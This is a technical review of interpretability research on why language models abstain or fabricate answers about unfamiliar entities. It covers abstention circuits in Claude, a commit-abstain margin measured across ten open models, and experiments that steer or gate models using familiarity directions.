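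The graph for the first word of the Batkin apology has two competing pathways. In one, features related to sport raise the scores of the names of sports. In the other, which is stronger here, "can't answer" features raise the score of the apology. These features are typically active when the assistant corrects a question's premise or says that it lacks information. Their main input comes from features that are active on almost any chat prompt, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call abstention the default. They also get input from "unfamiliar name" features, which respond to the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names. The "unfamiliar name" features therefore also appear to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

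When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a set of "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are then weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the model abstains when asked about Batkin because nothing has inhibited the default "can't answer" features, so it doesn't need to detect that he is unfamiliar.

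The intervention results are mostly consistent with this. Turning up the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question made Claude name a sport, apparently at random (chess, in one case). Turning down the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The random choice of sport suggests that the features let Claude answer but don't supply the answer itself.

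In one test, contrary to the account, turning up the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model abstain. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes that were large compared with the features' activity on the original prompts, so Che and Li's objection to steering beyond natural values applies here too. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. For evidence, they rely mainly on changes in what the model writes, because the editing method guarantees that some changes in other features will match the graph.

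The evidence also comes from a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present these cases as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts, but they don't estimate how often it determines the answer.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The default of abstaining can fail when the model recognises a person but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

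On the Batson question, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features were. Turning up the "known answer" features made Claude invent a paper, and the effect grew with the size of the change. On the Karpathy question, several of the features found with Michael Jordan were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially turned down the features shared with Jordan, the "can't answer" features became more active, and Claude eventually abstained.

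This suggests that Claude treats a familiar name as a sign that it can answer. That usually works, because a model tends to have more facts about people it has often encountered. But it would fail in a model like Brzezinka's smallest Bielik, whose activations marked famous athletes as familiar although it couldn't describe any of them reliably. If that model abstained only when it didn't recognize a name, it would answer questions about all 42 famous athletes and get many wrong.

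The Karpathy error also resembles the association-driven errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect. The model used real information about his field to produce a plausible title. A stronger unfamiliarity signal wouldn't prevent this, since Karpathy is already familiar to the model. It would need a signal tied to the particular fact.

Abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on the character the prompt sets up as well as on missing knowledge. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told the model that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, although without that instruction it gives the correct answer, 3√3. The attribution graph linked features for role-playing as a child to "I don't know". A feature for problems that can't easily be solved also contributed. That feature was active when the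 prompt specified a graduate student too, but the model still answered.

### Attempts to replicate the Claude result

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. The closest attempt is an informal forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, which uses a similar feature decomposition on Google's open base model. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. When the prompt named Batkin instead, its top choice was "golf" at 12.1%, with "basketball" at 3.4%.

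The experimenter found 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt.

| Strength of the added Jordan features | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin | Top prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |
| 10× | 0.6% | course |

This result supports the Claude account less than it may seem to. The added features probably include some that represent basketball, so the result may show only that copying information about Jordan makes the model predict Jordan's sport. In Claude, the sport was apparently random, which points to a more general switch. The Gemma model is also a base model, so it has no default abstention to switch off.

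Deleting features did not reveal a compact circuit either. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing as many random features lowered it by about 29. Removing the 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein, but for none of the invented names, caused a drop of only 1.8 points, compared with 7.0 points for 535 random features. The post leaves open whether Gemma spreads entity recognition over thousands of features or whether the tools used to study it split up something that Anthropic's tools would have kept together.

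Ferrando and colleagues found related latents, and Vicentino looked for similar ones in a larger model. But neither study tested whether a general "can't answer" pathway is active until a familiar name inhibits it. No one has yet independently replicated that part of the Claude account.

### Measuring the balance before the first word

Nguyen and colleagues start from the output and work backwards. They study what they call unsupported commitment, in which a model gives a substantive answer although its activations contain signs that the question is unanswerable. They divide the model's vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set has 17 tokens that often begin an abstention, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unclear". The commitment set is everything else. The commit-abstain margin is

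Δ = highest score in the commitment set − highest score in the abstention set

where the scores are those the model computes just before its first word. If Δ is positive and the software picks the most probable token, the model starts an answer. If Δ is negative, it starts an abstention.

In the paper's main example, Qwen 3.5 4B receives a question with no known answer, and the margin is +3.25. Under the softmax function, this margin makes the best opening of an answer exp(3.25) ≈ 26 times as probable as the best opening of an abstention. Some components near the end of the network push towards abstention, but they would have had to lower the margin by another 3.25 to change the outcome.

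The first word of a reply doesn't always show whether the model is abstaining, since "I" can also begin an answer such as "I think it was 1987". Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the models write full replies, and found that the sign of the margin matched the reply in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then abstained.

They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ mixes answerable questions with ones that nobody can answer, such as questions about unsolved problems or the future. SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a passage, which sometimes doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of those documents.

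The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. It separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The margin is computed from the final residual stream, so the residual stream must contain at least this much information about answerability. Even so, the margin favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 9B to 41% in Gemma 4B.

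Models also made the opposite error. Averaging the published results over the ten models gives these rates for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions where the margin favours an answer | Answerable questions where it favours abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |

On MuSiQue, wrongly abstaining was four times as common as wrongly answering. Qwen 9B, which answered the fewest unanswerable questions, abstained on 45% of the answerable ones. The explanation that abstention signals are generally too weak fits the first two benchmarks better than it fits MuSiQue.

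### Splitting the margin between components

The residual stream is a sum, so the margin can be split into parts. The score of token t is z_t = u_t · r + b_t, where r is the final residual stream, u_t is a fixed vector for that token and b_t is a constant. Let c be the top commitment token and a the top abstention token. Subtracting one score from the other gives

Δ = (u_c − u_a) · r + (b_c − b_a)

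and r is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention heads and feed-forward networks. If o_k is the output of component k at the last position of the prompt, its contribution to the margin is

v_k = (u_c − u_a) · o_k

and Δ = κ + Σ v_k, where κ collects the constants and the starting vector. A positive contribution favours an answer and a negative one favours abstaining. (The model rescales the residual stream before computing the scores. The calculation treats that scaling factor as fixed.)

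In one case study, Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 3B whether measures such as data sharing could improve monitoring of multiple sclerosis patients. KUQ labels this question unanswerable, but the model answered yes. The margin was +7.94. The paper lists the contributions of 20 components from the circuit.

| Part of the model | Contribution to the margin |
| --- | --- |
| Feed-forward network in layer 19 | +8.27 |
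| Feed-forward network in layer 21 | −2.29 |
| Feed-forward network in layer 27 | −2.73 |
| The other 17 listed components | +1.28 |
| Everything else | +3.41 |
| Total | +7.94 |

The feed-forward network in layer 19 contributes 8.27 to the margin, which is more than the whole margin of 7.94. Without that contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would be −0.33 and the model would begin an abstention. In practice, removing it would also change what later layers contribute, because they depend on layer 19's output.

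The second case study is harder to explain in the same way, because the listed components don't account for the model's decision to answer. Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and was asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The listed components together contributed −5.22, which strongly favours abstaining, but the full margin was about +1.4. Everything outside the list must therefore have contributed about +6.6.

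The reply was "Labour's key figures did not return", which is a fair correction of the question. But it counts as an unsupported answer because it doesn't begin with one of the 17 abstention tokens.

### Finding the circuit with gates

A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters, since other components might make up for its absence. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each candidate attention head and feed-forward network by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate at 0 removes the component, and a gate at 1 leaves it unchanged. Fitting adjusts only the gates, not the model's weights.

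They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. With y equal to 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, this means minimising

task loss = −average of (2y − 1)Δ

From that starting point, they fitted the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. If a component makes no difference to the task, its gate follows the pressure. A component is "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. Components of both kinds make up the commit-abstain circuit.

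The method found a circuit in every model, containing between 2.0% and 11.8% of the components, with a median of 5.2%. Feed-forward networks made up about a quarter of the circuit. A component had to receive the same label in at least eight of ten runs from different random starting points.

The circuit is small partly because only 72 to 87 components per model went into the gating. But when Nguyen and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of candidates in three models, they found at most two more components of either kind. The circuit's contributions alone gave the right sign of the margin in 88.4% of cases, and most mismatches were cases where the margin was close to zero.

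### What the two labels mean

The names of the two kinds of component are easy to misread. The gating procedure does not ask whether a component pushes towards an answer. It responds to the difference

average contribution on answerable questions − average contribution on unanswerable questions

and the label follows the sign of that difference. The first row of this table is an example from the paper's appendix, and the second is its mirror image.

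| Average contribution on answerable questions | On unanswerable questions | Difference | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| −0.3 | −1.5 | +1.2 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the first row always favours answering, and the one in the second row always favours abstaining. Both effects are strongest when the model should abstain. Calling the second component "commitment-promoting" is misleading, since it does what a model needs to abstain at the right time. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many components in each group are of this kind.

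This makes one of their results less surprising. They removed the circuit's components and counted how many of the 1,500 test questions switched between abstention and an answer, in either direction. On average, removing the commitment-promoting components made models abstain less, although the components' name implies that models would abstain more.

| Model | Abstention components removed: to answer / to abstention | Commitment components removed: to answer / to abstention |
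| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 14.5% / 8.6% | 60.0% / 0.0% |
| Phi-4 mini | 44.8% / 0.4% | 44.9% / 0.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.9% / 17.5% | 17.6% / 1.9% |
| Gemma 4B | 19.7% / 17.9% | 7.3% / 12.5% |
| Average of all ten | 17.1% / 7.8% | 31.7% / 3.4% |

In Llama 8B, nearly every abstention turned into an answer. The AUROC of the margin also fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the experimenters removed the same number of random components from outside the circuit. In Qwen 4B, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment-promoting components maintain the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. If many of these components resemble the second row of the label table, removing them would remove both the difference and the abstentions.

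Removing the abstention-promoting components lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, but it moved many borderline cases across zero. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that these components correct the model towards abstention. However, Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini account for most of the shift towards answering. In the other eight models, 9.2% of questions moved to an answer and 9.5% to an abstention, so the components were not correcting those models towards abstention overall.

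### The order in which they act

Nguyen and colleagues also added up the contributions layer by layer for unanswerable questions. The running total rose until about 80% of the way through the network, whether the model went on to answer or abstain. It then dropped sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% and then dropped, but not far enough. They call this pattern "accumulate-yet-undercorrect".

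The positions of the components show the same order less clearly. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumber abstention-promoting ones over the first 80% of the layers. But in Gemma 4B the ratio over those layers is 1.1 to 1, lower than the 1.4 to 1 over the whole network, so its commitment-promoting components aren't concentrated early. Abstention-promoting components sit later on average than commitment-promoting ones by 14% of the network's depth in Llama 8B, 13% in Gemma 12B and only 2% in Gemma 4B.

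A model can register the problem earlier than the layers that contribute to abstention, because the contribution v_k counts only what a component writes directly into the final scores. An earlier component can detect that a passage lacks the answer and pass that information to later layers, which then write the abstention. Familiarity probes reach high scores well before the last fifth of the network, so a model can have the relevant information long before the running total turns towards abstention.

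### Amplifying each side

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs by a factor α. With factors up to 3, the effects were in the direction the labels implied, but amplifying either kind of component mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components lowered the abstention rate on answerable questions from 32.0% to 21.0% and raised the answer rate on unanswerable ones from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components lowered the answer rate on unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% and raised the abstention rate on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%.

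Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of 10 or more almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but wrong answers persisted when the abstention-promoting components were amplified as strongly, and the effect seen at smaller factors often disappeared. In Qwen 4B, the rate of wrong answers fell from 38.0% to 14.7% at a factor of 3, then returned to 38.0% at a factor of 100.

The model's normalisation step explains why the effect levels off. It divides the residual stream R by its overall size, so when a component's output h is multiplied by a very large α,

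norm(R + αh) ≈ norm(αh) = norm(h)

and neither R nor the exact value of α matters any more. The next layer receives little except the direction of h. Nguyen and colleagues infer that commitment-promoting directions are enough to produce an answer by themselves, while abstention-promoting directions are not enough to produce an abstention.

Extreme amplification may also produce this result by breaking the model. The abstention set has 17 tokens, and the commitment set has the rest of the vocabulary. A broken model's most probable next token could be almost anything, so it would usually count as a commitment. Wrong abstentions would then disappear and wrong answers would remain, which is close to what happened in most models. The Gemma base model in the forum post broke down in a similar way when the experimenter amplified features five or ten times. The results for small amplification factors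 are therefore better evidence about how the circuit normally works.

### A classifier that reads the circuit

The margin adds all the contributions into one number, which may lose some information. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the individual contributions of the circuit's 16 to 64 components, plus a few summary statistics, to predict the probability that a question is answerable. The system abstains if this probability is below a threshold chosen on separate data. The table gives averages over the ten models and three benchmarks.

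| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the margin | 0.782 | 69.2% |
| Network reading random components outside the circuit | 0.757 | 69.4% |
| HaMI, a detector that reads full activations | 0.838 | 79.2% |
| Network reading the circuit | 0.864 | 81.4% |

The network improved accuracy by 12.2 points over the model's own margin. A logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from the inputs rather than the network's extra complexity. The network also improved on the margin in all 24 tests on two benchmarks it had not seen, by 6.9 points on average. Those tests included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but Nguyen and colleagues had to find a new circuit and train a new network for each.

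Some of the 12.2 points probably come from choosing a better threshold. On MuSiQue, Llama 8B's margin had an AUROC of 0.875, but its accuracy was only 62% because the model abstained on 74% of the answerable questions. Moving the threshold away from zero would correct many of those errors without looking inside the circuit. The rise in AUROC from 0.782 to 0.864 is better evidence that the separate contributions contain extra information, because AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold. The advantage over HaMI, the strongest competing method, was 2.2 points of accuracy.

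Most of the gain also comes from questions that the model should have answered, where wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Since the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the published accuracies imply that wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The classifier therefore removed only about a sixth of the unsupported answers that the study set out to explain.

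### Do the two accounts conflict?

Claude abstains by default and answers only when recognition of the entity switches that default off. In the ten open models, the running total favours an answer from early on, so abstaining requires a late correction. These descriptions don't contradict each other because they are based on measurements of different things.

The Claude account describes what happens when no evidence comes in, while the commit-abstain account describes when components write directly to the final scores. The Claude account traces chains of features in which one inhibits another, whether or not either writes directly to the output. A "can't answer" feature could be active by default in the middle of the network but affect the output only through heads and feed-forward networks near the end. The running total of direct contributions would then favour an answer until late in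 the network, even though abstention was the default.

Nguyen and colleagues' screening would tend to miss the earlier part of such a chain, because they chose candidates by direct contribution at the last position of the prompt. A component that recognises "Michael Jordan" at the name and only passes that information on would rarely be chosen. The two studies could therefore cover different stages of the same process. The Batkin graph also includes the final stage, since its sports features and "can't answer" features compete over the first word.

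The accounts differ over why a model fabricates. In the Karpathy case, recognition has inhibited the abstention signal, whereas in an unsupported commitment, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the signal is active but outweighed. Amplifying the signal could help in the second case but would do little in the first, where a familiar name has already switched it off. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by collecting fabricated answers and checking whether the features that normally precede an abstention are active.

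Both accounts may also be right, but about different models. The default in Claude depends on the chat format, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to training after the base-model stage. Other developers train differently, and the ten open models vary widely in how readily they answer. Nobody has yet computed both attribution graphs and the commit-abstain margin on the same model and questions.

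### From unanswerable questions to unfamiliar entities

Applying the commit-abstain circuit to questions about someone like Allan Peiper requires a further inference, because Nguyen and colleagues tested questions that nobody can answer, or that a given passage doesn't answer. Peiper's birthplace is on record, so the question about it is answerable even though the model doesn't know the answer. Nguyen and colleagues state that their study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. The Karpathy error is of that kind, as is every fabrication about a real but obscure person.

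The cues for abstaining may also differ. The wording of a question about the future can show that it has no answer, and a model can compare a question with a passage by attending to both. "Where was Allan Peiper born?" has the same form as a question about a famous cyclist, and only the name indicates that the model may lack the answer. Different cues could still activate the same late components, because abstentions begin with similar words whatever the reason.

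An experimenter could test this fairly easily by using matched questions about known and unknown entities to find the components that distinguish the two, then counting how many of those components belong to the circuit found with KUQ or SQuAD 2.0. A large overlap would suggest that the familiarity signal feeds into a general mechanism for abstaining. If the overlap were small, a model could be good at rejecting unanswerable questions and still invent a birthplace for Peiper.

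## Steering and gating with the familiarity signal

If a model registers that Allan Peiper is unfamiliar but invents a birthplace for him anyway, an engineer can still use the familiarity signal without retraining the model. The engineer can steer the model so that it abstains by itself, or gate its answers with separate software. The software reads a score from the activations and, if the score is below a threshold, withholds the answer or sends the question to a search engine. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the commit-abstain circuit is a gate.

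Gating works with any score that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Steering also needs a direction that affects later layers in the intended way, which a good detector may not provide.

### A perfect detector that increases fabrication

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 50 questions about real entities and 50 about invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and tried six ways of separating the two groups.

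| Detector | Where it reads | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Residual stream, from layer 5 | AUROC 1.000 |
| One attention head | Layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Spread over the five likeliest next tokens | Layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One SAE latent | Layer 22 | Active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones |
| Length of the name's input vector | Before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

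The last detector runs before the model has computed anything, so it can only use the tokens in the name. Names like "Norlandia" are easy to spot from their spelling alone. Galeone and colleagues reply that the attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones (0.993). They take this as evidence against a purely superficial difference, but obscure names often contain rare tokens too.

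They then tried to steer the model with the signal. Subtracting the average activation for real entities from the average for invented ones gave a direction that separated the two groups perfectly. Adding this direction made the model abstain less and fabricate more, although it should have made entities look less familiar and abstention more likely. Amplifying the SAE latent by a factor of up to 50 did not change abstention, and neither did switching off the 500 neurons that best separated the groups.

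Galeone and colleagues got better results with a second detection direction, which they built from the model's output layer. This layer has a vector for each token that raises the token's score when added to the residual stream. They averaged the vectors of tokens that open cautious replies and subtracted the average for tokens that open confident ones. They built an abstention direction the same way.

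| Direction | Tokens it raises | Tokens it lowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Abstention | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

This detection direction also separates invented from real entities almost perfectly. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 of 26 cut the fabrication rate on 100 invented entities from about 70% to about 40%, and the model didn't wrongly decline to answer about any of 50 real ones. However, these layers are so close to the output that the direction may simply raise the scores of words like "Unfortunately", so the improvement doesn't show that the model has started to use what it registers about the entity.

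### What an angle of 83 degrees means

The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the hand-picked detection and abstention directions, it is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Moving the activation one unit along the detection direction therefore moves it only 0.12 units along the abstention direction.

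In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and the typical cosine between two random directions is

1 / √2304 ≈ 0.02

so 0.12 is about six times the chance level but still very far from alignment. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and almost the same value in Gemma before and after chat training (0.1197 and 0.1200). They conclude that pretraining already sets detection and abstention apart.

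The token lists suggest a simpler explanation. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. Each token has a weight of 1/5 in the detection direction and 1/4 in the abstention direction, so each shared token contributes 1/20 to the dot product, positive for "I" and "The" and negative for "It". If the vectors of different tokens were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine would be

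(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

where 0.4 and 0.5 are the squared lengths of the two directions before rescaling. The overlap between the lists is thus enough to produce a value close to 0.12. Real token vectors don't meet those conditions exactly, but the calculation would explain why the figure is so stable, since the lists were the same for every model.

The direction computed from activations avoids this problem. Its cosine with the abstention direction is −0.06, which Galeone and colleagues treat as close to chance. But even a cosine near zero doesn't show that a model fails to connect detection with abstention, because a good detector can point in a different direction from the one that changes behaviour. Suppose a model has two activations, x₁ = f + n and x₂ = n, where f is familiarity and n is unrelated noise. The best detector is x₁ − x₂, which equals f because the noise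 cancels. Familiar and unfamiliar names differ on average only in x₁, so an experimenter who wanted to imitate that difference would change only x₁.

Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine doesn't predict how well a behaviour can be steered. They used formatting as a comparison, because Gemma normally wraps data in code markers and a single direction reliably stops it. That direction is nearly at right angles to a detector computed separately from activations, just as with invented entities. Models with similar cosines also behave differently. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, abstained on every invented entity, while Gemma fabricated most of the time. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the useful test is whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The formatting direction does so almost perfectly, but the abstention direction separates invented from real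 entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

### Does copying the name drown out the signal?

Galeone and colleagues propose that the detection signal fails because a stronger process copies the entity's name into the answer. When they converted the layer-25 activation for "Norlandia" into next-token probabilities, the fragment "Nor" got about 99%. Removing the detection component hardly changed this. The rest of the activation was typically about 12 times as large as the detection component.

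That ratio actually means the detection component is unusually large, because with 2,304 dimensions, the rest of an activation is typically about 48 times as large as its component along a random direction. The imbalance was even greater for real entities, about which the model answers correctly, so it can't by itself explain why the model fabricates. The study also reports that Gemma's fabricated answers most often begin with "The" or "In", which is odd if "Nor" really has a probability of 99% just before the output. Name copying may well affect these answers, but the evidence doesn't show that it keeps the model from abstaining.

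### The 15-degree rotation

To combine the two hand-picked directions, Galeone and colleagues started from the detection direction and turned it towards the abstention direction. They first removed the part of the abstention direction that lies along the detection direction, then rescaled the remainder to length 1:

d_⊥ = (d_abstain − 0.12 d_detect) / √(1 − 0.12²)

The rotated direction is

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_⊥

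and for 15 degrees this gives

d(15°) = 0.966 d_detect + 0.259 d_⊥

The new direction still points mostly along the detection direction, but its angle to the abstention direction has fallen from 83 to 68 degrees (a rise in cosine from 0.12 to 0.37).

They chose 15 degrees after trying six angles on 20 invented and 20 real entities, then tested it on 115 other questions.

| Questions | Number | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
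| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obviously invented names | 30 | 40% abstentions | 73% abstentions |
| Subtler inventions | 30 | 13% abstentions | 60% abstentions |
| Well-known real entities | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real entities | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The model wrongly abstained on one of the 55 real entities, when asked about Hieronymus Bosch's painting *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. Weaker steering caused no wrong abstentions but raised the two abstention rates only to 57% and 33%.

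The increase in abstention is too large to be chance, but the true rate of wrong abstentions is uncertain. It was one in 55 in this test and could be almost 10%. The questions about real entities were also easy for the model, which answered all 20 obscure ones correctly without steering. Names such as "Karvistan" are obviously invented, and even the subtle group includes questions like "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" A real but obscure person like Peiper would be a harder test.

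It is also unclear whether the rotation helped. On the 20 invented entities used to choose the angle, abstention was 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated detection direction and 90% with the rotated one. The last two figures differ by one question. Galeone and colleagues say this test was too small to compare angles, and the larger test compares the rotated direction with no steering but not with the unrotated direction.

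The steering could leave answers about real entities intact without using any information about familiarity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the vector lowers the commit-abstain margin by 3 on every question. If the margin starts at 2 for Norlandia and 9 for France, the model will abstain on Norlandia, where its answer was weakly supported, and still answer about France.

### One familiarity direction that works both ways

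Brzezinka got a much stronger result in Gemma-4-12B. He used the athletes from his first study, and subtracted the average activation for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the famous ones. This gave a familiarity direction d at layer 30, a little under two thirds of the way through the network. As the model wrote its answer, he changed the activation h at every position to

h + α · rms(h) · d

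where rms(h), the length of h divided by √3840, keeps doses comparable between layers. A negative α makes every athlete look less familiar.

At α = −24, abstention on famous athletes rose from 24% to 100%. At α = +8 and above, abstention on the obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. The added vector was about 39% as long as h at α = −24 and 13% at α = +8. Random vectors of the same length never produced an abstention. They often turned the output into nonsense, and always did so at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

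Brzezinka also built a direction at layer 44 from the unfamiliar athletes alone, subtracting the average activation for those the model described from the average for those on which it abstained. Steering with this direction could reduce abstention from 73% to 36% but hardly increased it, and it had no effect on famous athletes. Its cosine with the familiarity direction was −0.14, so less familiar athletes lie slightly further towards abstention. This alignment is almost as weak as the one in Gemma 2, yet in this model the familiarity direction completely controlled abstention in both groups.

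He estimated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. It separated famous from unfamiliar athletes about equally well when he left some names out of the calculation (0.800 compared with 0.802), but he did not repeat the steering on new names. The steering was also large and affected every position, so Che and Li's objection to SAE steering applies here too. The experiment shows that changing the direction's value can control abstention, but not that its normal values control it.

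### Why the two results differ

Brzezinka's direction steers almost perfectly, even though it separates familiar from unfamiliar names with an AUROC of only 0.80. The direction that Galeone and colleagues computed from activations separates the names perfectly but steers the wrong way. Detection accuracy therefore can't explain the difference in steering, but the two experiments also differ in model, layer, how the direction was constructed, and the model's existing tendency to abstain.

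The effect of steering probably depends to some extent on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that directions for missing knowledge raised abstention strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B resisted the steering that worked on the 2-billion-parameter version. But Ferrando and colleagues had already made the 2-billion-parameter version abstain on nearly every unknown entity, so that Gemma model can respond to a familiarity direction.

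The choice of layer may better explain the difference. Ferrando and colleagues took their unknown-entity latent from layer 15, while the SAE latent that had no effect in Galeone and colleagues' experiments came from layer 22 of the same model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered Qwen3-4B at every layer and found that the effects were concentrated in the middle layers. Steering at a later layer may leave too few layers after it to turn unfamiliarity into an abstention.

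Itai and colleagues also compared two ways of building the direction. One used matched questions that differed only in whether the entity was real or fictional, and the other used answerable and unanswerable questions from unrelated data sets. The matched questions gave a consistently stronger direction, but it also made the model abstain more on questions it should answer. Differences in wording can end up in the direction and weaken it, which might explain why the direction in Gemma 2 backfired. Galeone and colleagues found that the tokens promoted by that direction had a mixture of meanings, and suspected that it captured differences between the prompts. Brzezinka's prompts differed only in the name, and his unfamiliar group included real people, so oddly spelled names had less influence.

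Fitting a better probe would probably not help. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two group averages, Σ measures how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for this variation, like the noise-cancelling detector described earlier, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of averages. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was. The best truthfulness probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of averages when both disturbed unrelated text equally. This can't explain the failure in Gemma 2, where the direction that backfired was itself a difference of averages.

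The model's existing tendency to abstain may be the most important factor. Before any steering, Gemma-4-12B abstained far more often on the unfamiliar athletes than on the famous ones, so the difference between the two groups' average activations may include preparation for abstaining as well as familiarity. Sadeghi and Becker note the same problem with their own direction for "unknown", because 68% to 92% of the questions in that group led to abstentions. Computing the direction only from names about which the model gives a substantive answer could remove much of this influence. Brzezinka has not tested whether the familiarity direction can make Bielik, PLLuM or Qwen3 abstain, which they never did in his tests.

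### Which answers steering changes

Sadeghi and Becker tested their "unknown" direction on 4,000 questions from PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure entities. Each model gave its most probable answer and five sampled at random. When all six were wrong, they classed the most probable answer as uncertain if it appeared in at most two of the five samples, and as confident if it appeared in at least four. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate. In the gated version, they applied steering only to questions that a probe had flagged before the model answered.

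| Model | Uncertain errors, all steered | Uncertain errors, gated | Confident errors, all steered | Correct answers, all steered | Correct answers, gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 29 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 25 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 17 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Steering changed many uncertain errors but hardly any confident ones. Random directions also affected uncertain answers more than confident ones, though much less strongly, which is consistent with the idea that almost any perturbation can change a weakly supported answer. This limits the usefulness of steering, because an error is hardest to notice by asking again when the model repeats the same invented birthplace every time.

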